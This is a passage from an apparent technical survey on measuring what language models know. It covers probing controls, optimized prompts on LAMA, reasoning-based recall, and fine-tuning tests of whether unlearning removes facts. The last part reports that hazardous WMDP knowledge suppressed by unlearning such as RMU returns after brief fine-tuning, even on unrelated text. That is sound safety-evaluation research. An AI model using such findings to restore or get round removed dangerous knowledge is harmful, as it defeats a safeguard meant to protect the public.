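According to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, it makes no sense to ask whether the model encoded the grammar or the probe learned it. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring information. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label $T$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces it. Processing data can lose information about a label but never add any. A model such as BERT, another early language model, computes its representation from the sentence $S$ alone. If no two sentences get exactly the same representation, which is almost certain, then a function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ exists that recovers the sentence, and

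$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S)))\;=\;I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal. BERT's representation therefore contains exactly as much information about the grammar as the plain text does, and that amount depends on English rather than on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because any real probe gives only a lower bound on the information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound.

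Pimentel and colleagues also consider random word tags an unnatural control. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it has the same tag everywhere. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns each word's tag from the training data and assigns the most common tag to new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memory, which is a large part of knowing a language.

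Their alternative, the control function, keeps the real labels and degrades the representation instead. A function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces the representation of a word in its sentence with one that depends only on the word, such as a vector from fastText, a standard set of word vectors. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,\mathbf{c}) = I(T;R)-I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

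In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. On the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Most of the information about parts of speech that probes had found in BERT was therefore available from the word alone.

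### Ease of extraction

In the other six languages, the gain for parts of speech was negative. In Turkish, for example, the probe on fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on BERT left 0.36. The true gain cannot be negative, because anyone who has the BERT representation could in principle work out the word and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes, with limited training data, could not learn to extract all the information in the representation. So even their own results depended on how hard the information was to extract as well as on how much of it there was.

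Defining knowledge by information alone brings back the broadest definition, under which a predictor knows how the dominoes will fall and what an encrypted book says. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge another reading of Hewitt and Liang, in which BERT makes grammar easier to extract from a sentence. They say that ease of extraction is hard to define precisely, that it is certainly more than the number of layers in a probe, and that probing research should focus on it. A cost-based definition starts from ease of extraction. It doesn't matter under this definition that the plain text holds the same information as the activations, because extracting the answer can take far more work from one than from the other.

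A short calculation in Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, supports this reply. Let $p$ be the true probability of each label given the representation, and $q$ the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's average loss is then

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. Zhu and Rudzicz note that a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid after all. The formula has a further consequence when combined with Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. If every representation that preserves the sentence has the same $I(T;R)$, the first two terms are constant, and any difference in loss between two such representations lies entirely in the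 third. What a probe then measures is how well a learner of this kind, with this many labels, managed to read the representation.

Here, the general form's class of procedures is a type of probe, and the budget is the probe's size and its supply of labels. The control task tests whether that budget is large enough for the probe to learn an arbitrary list. The budget was clearly large enough for the probe with 1,000 hidden units, so that probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The ten-unit version and the linear probes provide better evidence, though even the most selective probe learned 64% of the random tags. Selectivity shows how much a probe could have memorised, which may be more than it did. It is also a difference between two accuracies at one budget, so it doesn't measure the cost of elicitation. Measuring that cost requires other methods, such as minimum-description-length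 probing.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent because they estimate information with nearly the same error. They compared the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings and report close agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. Measuring a single criterion by accuracy and by loss gives about the same correlation, so the result suggests that all these measures are noisy more than it suggests that the two controls are interchangeable. Their derivation also assumes that the control label is independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because the word determines the label and can be recovered from the representation.

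### A prompt that learned the random labels

That assumption caused trouble for Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They wanted to do without a separate classifier, which might learn the task by itself. Instead, they placed up to 200 trained vectors in front of the sentence, like a prompt made of numbers instead of words, and the unchanged model GPT-2 responded with a symbol for one of the tags. They compared this prompt with a multilayer probe and a linear one, using both Hewitt and Liang's control and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

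| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 |

The two controls lead to opposite conclusions about the prompt. On a model with random weights, the prompt did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, which is right 12.58% of the time, so it seemed to have learned almost nothing by itself. But it learned the random tags better than either probe did, and its selectivity of 19.80 points was the lowest of the three.

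Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the idea that only the probe can learn a control task. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, because changing the network affected accuracy more than that idea would predict. When they trained on the random tags using the network with random weights, accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompt, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the multilayer probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear one.

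The random tags were not in GPT-2's pretraining data, so training the prompt must have taught all of them, even if the prompt relied on GPT-2 to recognise the words. The 74% accuracy shows that a prompt of this kind, with this many labels, can teach a large amount of arbitrary material. Scrambling the weights removes the knowledge, but it may also disable the prompt, which works only through the network, so either could explain the low score with random weights.

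A representation that makes words easy to identify can also cause the opposite mistake, making a property that the model represents look absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks probes over the training of two small Pythia models. For two properties of sentence structure, the length of a grammatical link and a word's depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity is negative throughout training. The paper's explanation is that the control requires only the word, which a linear probe can easily read off, while the real properties depend on context. Selectivity still rises steadily during training, so the models do seem to be learning something about both properties. A negative value means that the control was easier than the real task, and the model may still represent the property.

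In other experiments, the control has revealed real mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses multilayer probes to look for the colour of an object in six models' activations, and counts a probe as right if the correct answer is among its ten best guesses. The probes scored at least 0.82 on every model. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which words are colours and ignoring the object. The control probe matched or beat the real probe in all six models (in Llama, it scored 0.882 against 0.824), so the paper reports no evidence of the colour in any of them.

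### Two controls for chains of reasoning

A control has to match whatever shortcut is available in the data, and outside grammar that shortcut is often something other than the word itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. They had each model write out its reasoning, saved its activations at every step, and copied them one at a time into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label, keeping all the activations from any one question in either the training set or the test set.

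A probe could take a shortcut here by estimating how far along the model was in its reasoning, because early activations recover the answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this. Their origin control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position and memorising its label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the questions, so a probe can learn only that rate.

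Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, which is 0.5 by chance. On Llama, the real probes averaged 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. On Qwen, the averages were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The real probe beat the within-position control on every task for both models, so position explains only a small part of the result. On questions about causal judgement, however, Qwen's real probe scored 0.524, only just above the within-position control and slightly below the origin control.

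These controls address only position, so a probe could still rely on another feature of the text, such as whether the model had just written down a result. The probe detects whether the activations will lead to the right answer, not the answer itself.

### What each control can rule out

Fixed random labels, whether assigned by word or by position, test a probe's capacity to memorise. A low control score is good evidence that the probe did not succeed by memorising labels, but weaker evidence that it did not learn a rule. A probe too small to memorise a random list might still learn from the real labels that words ending in -ly are usually adverbs, because that rule takes few examples to learn and covers many words.

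Shuffling labels across individual examples is a different test, although papers often call both "random labels". It breaks every link between the activations and the label, so any score above the baseline points to a fault in the experiment, such as the same example appearing in training and test. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.332 on a three-way task, close to the baseline, while the real probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves any pattern that depends only on position, and its control probes also stay at the baseline.

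Shuffling the labels cannot show that a probe did no computation of its own. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts a model's final answer from its reasoning with an attention probe, which learns which parts of a text to combine. This probe scored 87.98% on DeepSeek-R1, against 31.85% for a linear probe. Attention probes trained on random labels did no better than chance, and *Reasoning Theater* infers that its probes read out information and do not perform extra computation. That doesn't follow, because a probe trained on random labels cannot learn what the final answer depends on, so it would score at chance however much computation it could perform. The large gap between the attention probe and the linear probe leaves open how much of the computation the attention probe did itself.

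Training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights tests whether the probe's score depends on the model's training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network that designs molecules predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, and probes on an untrained copy scored 0.581, so the scores were no evidence that the network had learned chemistry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains a sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights and also gets better than chance accuracy.

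A trained network may have learned something even if a probe is equally accurate on one with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Probes on the trained layer were worse at identifying words but just as good at grammar, so they probably relied on something else that ELMo had learned.

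A modern counterpart to control functions is to compare the probe with the input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one probe on activations and another on short strings of characters from the text, to see how much the wording reveals. *Conditional probing* (2021) takes a related approach and estimates how much usable information the activations add to a chosen baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor (how well some simple inputs predict the property) and a ceiling (how well the full input predicts it). In one small model, a change in the data lowered the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's position between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the model's representation had not got worse. Garg also re-examined four well-known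 studies of language models, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and the demographics of users. Some of the findings held up against a floor computed from the text, but the text largely explained others.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe found, which ARC's informal criterion requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting control tasks and then testing use separately, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A clear change is evidence that the model relied on the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. No change is inconclusive, because the model may also hold the information in a form the probe did not read.

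## Whether optimized prompts reveal facts or supply them

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights or add a classifier that could learn the task by itself. If a model correctly completes "Dante was born in" and the prompt doesn't mention Florence, the answer seems to have come from the model. But when researchers optimize a prompt, they usually use facts they already have, and information from those facts can end up in the prompt.

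### From written prompts to trained ones

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023), a survey of this research, traces it to a 2019 paper in which Fabio Petroni and colleagues proposed using language models as knowledge bases. Users could then ask for facts in ordinary language, and engineers would not need elaborate software to extract them from text. Petroni and colleagues' benchmark, LAMA, represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each relation, a person writes one sentence with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. This format suits BERT, which was trained to fill in blanked-out words. Later work mostly uses a part of LAMA that has 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts each and single-token answers. The model gets a fact right if the answer is its top choice for the blank.

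Petroni and colleagues treated the score as a lower bound. A correct completion shows that the model holds the fact, while a wrong one may only mean that the sentence was badly worded. Others therefore tried to raise the bound by finding better wordings, using training facts that did not appear in LAMA:

- LPAQA (2020) collects candidate sentences by mining text and paraphrasing, and keeps those that score best on the training facts.
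- AutoPrompt (2020) puts a fixed number of arbitrary tokens after the subject. It repeatedly swaps one of them for whichever token should make the right answers most probable, so the results are rarely readable.
- OptiPrompt (2021) doesn't use words at all. BERT converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts a few such vectors directly, training on 800 facts per relation.

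Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt and compared all the methods on BERT-base-cased. The handwritten sentences retrieved 31.1% of the facts, LPAQA 34.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%. If these figures are all lower bounds, BERT holds at least 50% more facts than the handwritten sentences retrieved. On capital cities, however, the handwritten sentences scored 68.0% and OptiPrompt only 59.6%.

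### What the training facts give away

The lower-bound reading assumes that facts about some people don't help predict facts about others, so learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple statistical models that learned from the training facts without using BERT. The first always gives the most common answer for the relation, and it got 17.3% of LAMA right. It does well where one answer dominates, as with native language, where 60% of the answers are French, and continents, where 72% are Antarctica. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, and it got 24.6%. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, where it can use the name "Chevrolet Impala" to predict that Chevrolet makes the car. It can also predict that anything with "football"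 in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

To find out whether prompts also exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained them on versions of BERT that could not know the facts. In one version, all the weights were random. In the other, only the vectors that represent tokens were random, so the network kept its trained layers but could no longer recognise words. Averaging the results over the 41 relations gives these accuracies, in per cent:

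| Method | Trained BERT | Random token vectors | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

On a reduced test set used to compare several models, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with trained BERT and 19.9% with random weights. Nearly all its correct answers with random weights came from making the network output the relation's most common answer.

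The results for single relations are more informative than the averages. For record labels, OptiPrompt raised the score from 9.6% to 45.5%, but it also scored 37.5% on the random network, so most of the gain probably came from the training facts. For the capitals of places, OptiPrompt scored 61.3% on trained BERT, no better than the handwritten sentence, and nothing on the random network, so those answers came from BERT.

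AutoPrompt's prompts can supply answers even though the method scored zero on the random network. On trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. To find out what position a person held, for example, it followed the name with "explorers voting municipal", an arrow and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for everyone. This happened even though AutoPrompt excluded proper nouns and correct answers from its prompts to prevent it. LPAQA's readable prompts can also shift the answers in this way. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%. Searching for a prompt is harder on a random network, so this control, like the one in Li, Cotterell and Sachan's study, can underestimate how much the search adds to a prompt for a trained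 network.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the naive Bayes classifier gets it right, or if either randomised BERT does after fine-tuning on the training facts. This made 10,546 facts easy and 23,493 hard. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Prompt | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
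| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten sentences by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so it is doubtful that most of its gain came from revealing facts. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is the best evidence that a better prompt revealed facts rather than supplying them.

The division between easy and hard facts is rough. BERT may know an easy fact even though the training facts could have supplied it. The handwritten sentences, which involved no training facts, also did better on the easy facts than on the hard ones. A hard fact is only one that these controls missed, and Zhong and colleagues say that some other pattern in the training data might still predict it. Training a prompt can also hide knowledge. LPAQA's prompt led BERT to place the mountain Snowdon in Europe,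 but with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt it answered Antarctica.

Later work has tried to remove the patterns. According to Youssef and colleagues, the WIKI-UNI dataset makes all answers equally common, and the LAMA-UHN dataset leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names. OptiPrompt still beat AutoPrompt on LAMA-UHN, 38.4% to 31.3%. Another approach corrects the model's output so that every answer is equally likely when the prompt names no subject.

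### How many answers fit in a prompt

The length of a prompt limits how much a search can store in it. BERT-base-cased has a vocabulary of about 29,000 tokens, so five tokens can carry at most

$$5\log_2 29{,}000 \approx 74 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose there are a thousand questions, each with a thousand equally likely answers, and no answer helps to predict another. Specifying one answer takes about 10 bits, and specifying them all takes about 10,000. There are about $2^{74}$ five-token prompts, so choosing one supplies at most about 74 bits, enough to specify seven answers. The search could also find a prompt that does well by luck. If the model knew nothing and each prompt produced a fresh set of random guesses, a typical prompt would get about one of the thousand questions right, and the best of all $2^{74}$ would get about 22. So if a five-token prompt gets several hundred right, the search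 can account for only a small part of that.

For a single question, 74 bits are more than enough for the prompt to contain the answer. Even if a filter bans the answer, someone who tried about a thousand wordings would probably find one that produces it. Picking that wording supplies the 10 bits, even though no word in the prompt gives the answer away. People do the same by hand when they keep rephrasing a question until the model gives the answer they already had in mind.

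Testing the prompt on facts that were not used in the search makes the evidence stronger. The search had no access to the test answers, so none of the 74 bits can be a stored answer to a particular test question. The prompt can still exploit a pattern that holds for both the search facts and the test facts. The calculation does not rule this out, because a pattern may take very few bits. For example, a single token that makes the model always answer "French" gets 60% of the native languages right. A prompt that works on many held-out facts is therefore much better evidence than one chosen for a single question, but only if the answers do not follow a simple pattern.

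Trained vectors weaken the limit because they are not restricted to a vocabulary. Five vectors of 768 numbers, at 32 bits per number, contain about 123,000 bits, twelve times what the thousand answers need. Much of this capacity may be unusable, since many slightly different vectors will have the same effect on the model, but experiments on storing text in vectors suggest that a lot of it is usable. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trains input vectors until a model can reproduce a given text from them. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. At that rate, five such vectors could hold 2,240 tokens, more than twice the length of a thousand one-token answers. High accuracy on the facts used to train a prompt like OptiPrompt's is therefore almost no evidence of what the model knows, and a useful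 test needs held-out facts and a control for patterns.

### Answers that a model ranks highly but does not give

A linear probe also consists of thousands of trained numbers, so the same caution applies to Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a probe recovers 40% more knowledge than output probabilities do. As a precaution, they chose relations with many possible answers, since a spouse is far harder to guess than a capital, which has only about 200 possibilities. They trained the probe on 500 questions per relation and removed any that also appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no one asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Cutting the training set to 250 questions per relation barely changed the results, so the probe seems to have needed only a general rule for telling right answers from wrong ones.

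That rule may not have depended only on what the model knows. One of the four relations is manufacturers, for which Zhong and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier reached 62.0% by matching names. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples, the model had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. The researchers had removed questions that contain the full answer, but the word "Volvo" remained, and a probe could learn to prefer answers that share a word with the question. That preference would also help with spouses who share a surname. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the 40% such clues explain.

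Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran a control of this kind on a different task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. Small models wrote the conclusions of logical arguments, and probes on their activations predicted which conclusions were right. When keyword matching determined the labels, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the probes. With more careful labels, the text features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points for a model with 4 billion parameters. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study are short names, for which length and format probably matter less, so this result doesn't refute theirs.

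In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time. But it usually preferred "YES" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. It ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe. Raising the cut-off, so that only stronger preferences counted as "YES", increased accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. This worked even when they chose the cut-off only by assuming that half the conclusions were valid. A cut-off treats every question alike and can't change the ranking, so the information about which conclusions were valid must have come from the model.

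Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%. The examples mostly supplied a better cut-off rather than teaching the model logic, since its ranking of the conclusions hardly improved, from 88.0% to 89.3%, while its preferences shifted until about half favoured "YES". The ranking itself may not reflect much logic. A probe given the conclusions without the premises still ranked them correctly 82% of the time, which suggests that many of the invalid ones just sounded implausible.

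Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a good objection to studies that compare a probe with the answers a model generates. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, who compared their probe with output probabilities and scored both by how they ranked the answers to each question, so a misplaced cut-off could not affect the scores.

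In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or, as a control, those of another model reading the same question. On factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models tested. This is partly because the same questions are hard for different models. On about 80% of the factual questions, both models were right or both were wrong. On the rest, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. A probe that predicts success may therefore mostly detect how hard the question is. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

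### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Researchers usually can't probe the largest commercial models, because the companies do not release the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used prompts instead. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then continued the text or answered a question about it. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers were right on either task. They counted it as known if more than half were right on each of four questions asked without the text. Two of these questions asked about the fact in its original direction, and two reversed it.

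GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

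The definitions account for some of this gap, because a model has to pass one test to count as having encoded a fact but four to count as knowing it. If it passed each of the four with probability 0.92, independently, it would pass them all only 72% of the time. In practice, much of the gap came from the reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

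The passages might also have supplied some of the answers. Calderon and colleagues cut each passage before the answer and chose facts that are hard to guess from the context, but a hundred words about a band still rule out most clubs as the answer. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, is a rough control. It was given the same passages and failed on 85% of the facts, so the passages do not give most of the answers away to a weak model. A stronger model could infer more from the same clues, so some of the 95–98% may be inference rather than memory. A better control would use passages about invented people and places, where a correct completion could only come from the clues.

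### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers supplies no outside facts, as long as it can't search the web, because the model writes the extra text itself. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. The unencoded facts serve as a control, since reasoning should rarely recover a fact that the model never stored. The control is imperfect because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could work out the answer.

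In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no deduction. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

A grader who knows the answer checks whether any of the hundred samples is right, so a lucky guess can count. If a question asks for a year and the model guesses evenly among 20 plausible ones, 100 samples will include the right year more than 99% of the time. Switching reasoning off gives a baseline with the same number of guesses, but reasoning might also make the guesses more varied, and so more likely to include the right answer by luck. Two findings count against this explanation. The gains also appeared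 on questions with very many possible answers, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistently right about a question.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. The filler contains no information about any question, which makes this unusually clean evidence that the model already had the answers. On the first set, however, the benefit declined once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

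The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. The model then named the tenth king correctly. Over both question sets, these lists of facts worked better than filler of similar length. A language model removed the statements, and it left in mentions of the answer that did not directly resolve the question, so some hints may have remained. Any hint would still have come from the model, so at worst the experiment overstates how much related facts help, and its results can't be explained by the prompt teaching the model new facts.

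The same process can introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Invented facts may therefore cause a model to miss an answer it has stored. Both errors may also have a common cause, such as a bad start to that attempt, and this comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

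## Whether fine-tuning recovers facts or teaches them

Fine-tuning can add far more information than a prompt can, because it may adjust millions or billions of weights. If a model states a fact after training on it, it may have learned the fact from that training. To find out what a model knew beforehand, an experimenter has to fine-tune it on some facts and ask about others.

### Training on some facts and testing others

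Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this test to models after machine unlearning. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, without damaging the rest. A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the answers or may only have stopped giving them.

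The test randomly splits the facts that the model was meant to forget into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that someone who knew everything in $T$ still couldn't work out a fact in $V$. Fine-tuning on $T$ then can't teach the model the facts in $V$, but it may undo whatever stops the model from answering, since the unlearning treated both sets alike.

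Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which general knowledge of history doesn't settle. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

which means that the final weights would not be predictably different if the true answer were 1949. High accuracy on $V$ shows that information about the answers remains. Low accuracy doesn't show that it has gone.

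They tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, hazardous knowledge (the WMDP benchmark), and random birthdays for made-up people. $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. One unlearning method raised the model's loss on the facts, another (RMU) disrupted its activations on the topic, and a third trained it on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

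For the three sets that the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights. The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original margin over chance.

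The result was different for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model scored near 100%, so little of the knowledge was recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had made only superficial changes, which unlearning could easily reverse.

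The birthdays were also the only set with a control. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, only slightly better than guessing. A control for the other three sets would have required a model pre-trained without those facts.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find facts that are certainly present. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the first half kept the facts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%. Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, allow similar checks. The test could still miss facts if the unlearning hid each one in a different part of the network. It also works poorly for abilities such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces.

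### What the training questions give away

Fine-tuning on some questions can help a model answer others even when the facts behind them are independent. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed and so with no prior knowledge of these authors, on up to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model pick the right option.

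WMDP has at least one such pattern. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Suppose a model lost every fact in unlearning but learned this rule from $T$. If the original model scored 60%, the recovery rate would be 77% with no facts recovered. Deeb and Roger removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information, but this wouldn't necessarily remove such patterns. Their result for historical dates is safer, because the options are all years, so none is longer than the others.

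Patterns probably don't explain all of the recovery on WMDP either. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on the biology questions after unlearning with RMU. After fine-tuning on just five examples from outside the forgotten material, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't teach hundreds of answers, and the longest-answer rule would score only 46%.

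Training on text with no relevant information gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning recovers facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-ran a benchmark in which models had unlearned trivia about Harry Potter. Earlier work had reported that descriptions of Harry Potter restored the answers better than unrelated text did, but it had trained for more steps on the larger datasets. With equal numbers of steps, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as the descriptions. Yoon, Hong and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with the original model's answers, a loose measure of correctness. But the filler cannot have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, so any facts that returned were already in the model.

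### Stored facts that fine-tuning fails to bring out

The held-out test can also miss facts that a model has memorised perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. The models learned these texts almost word for word. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

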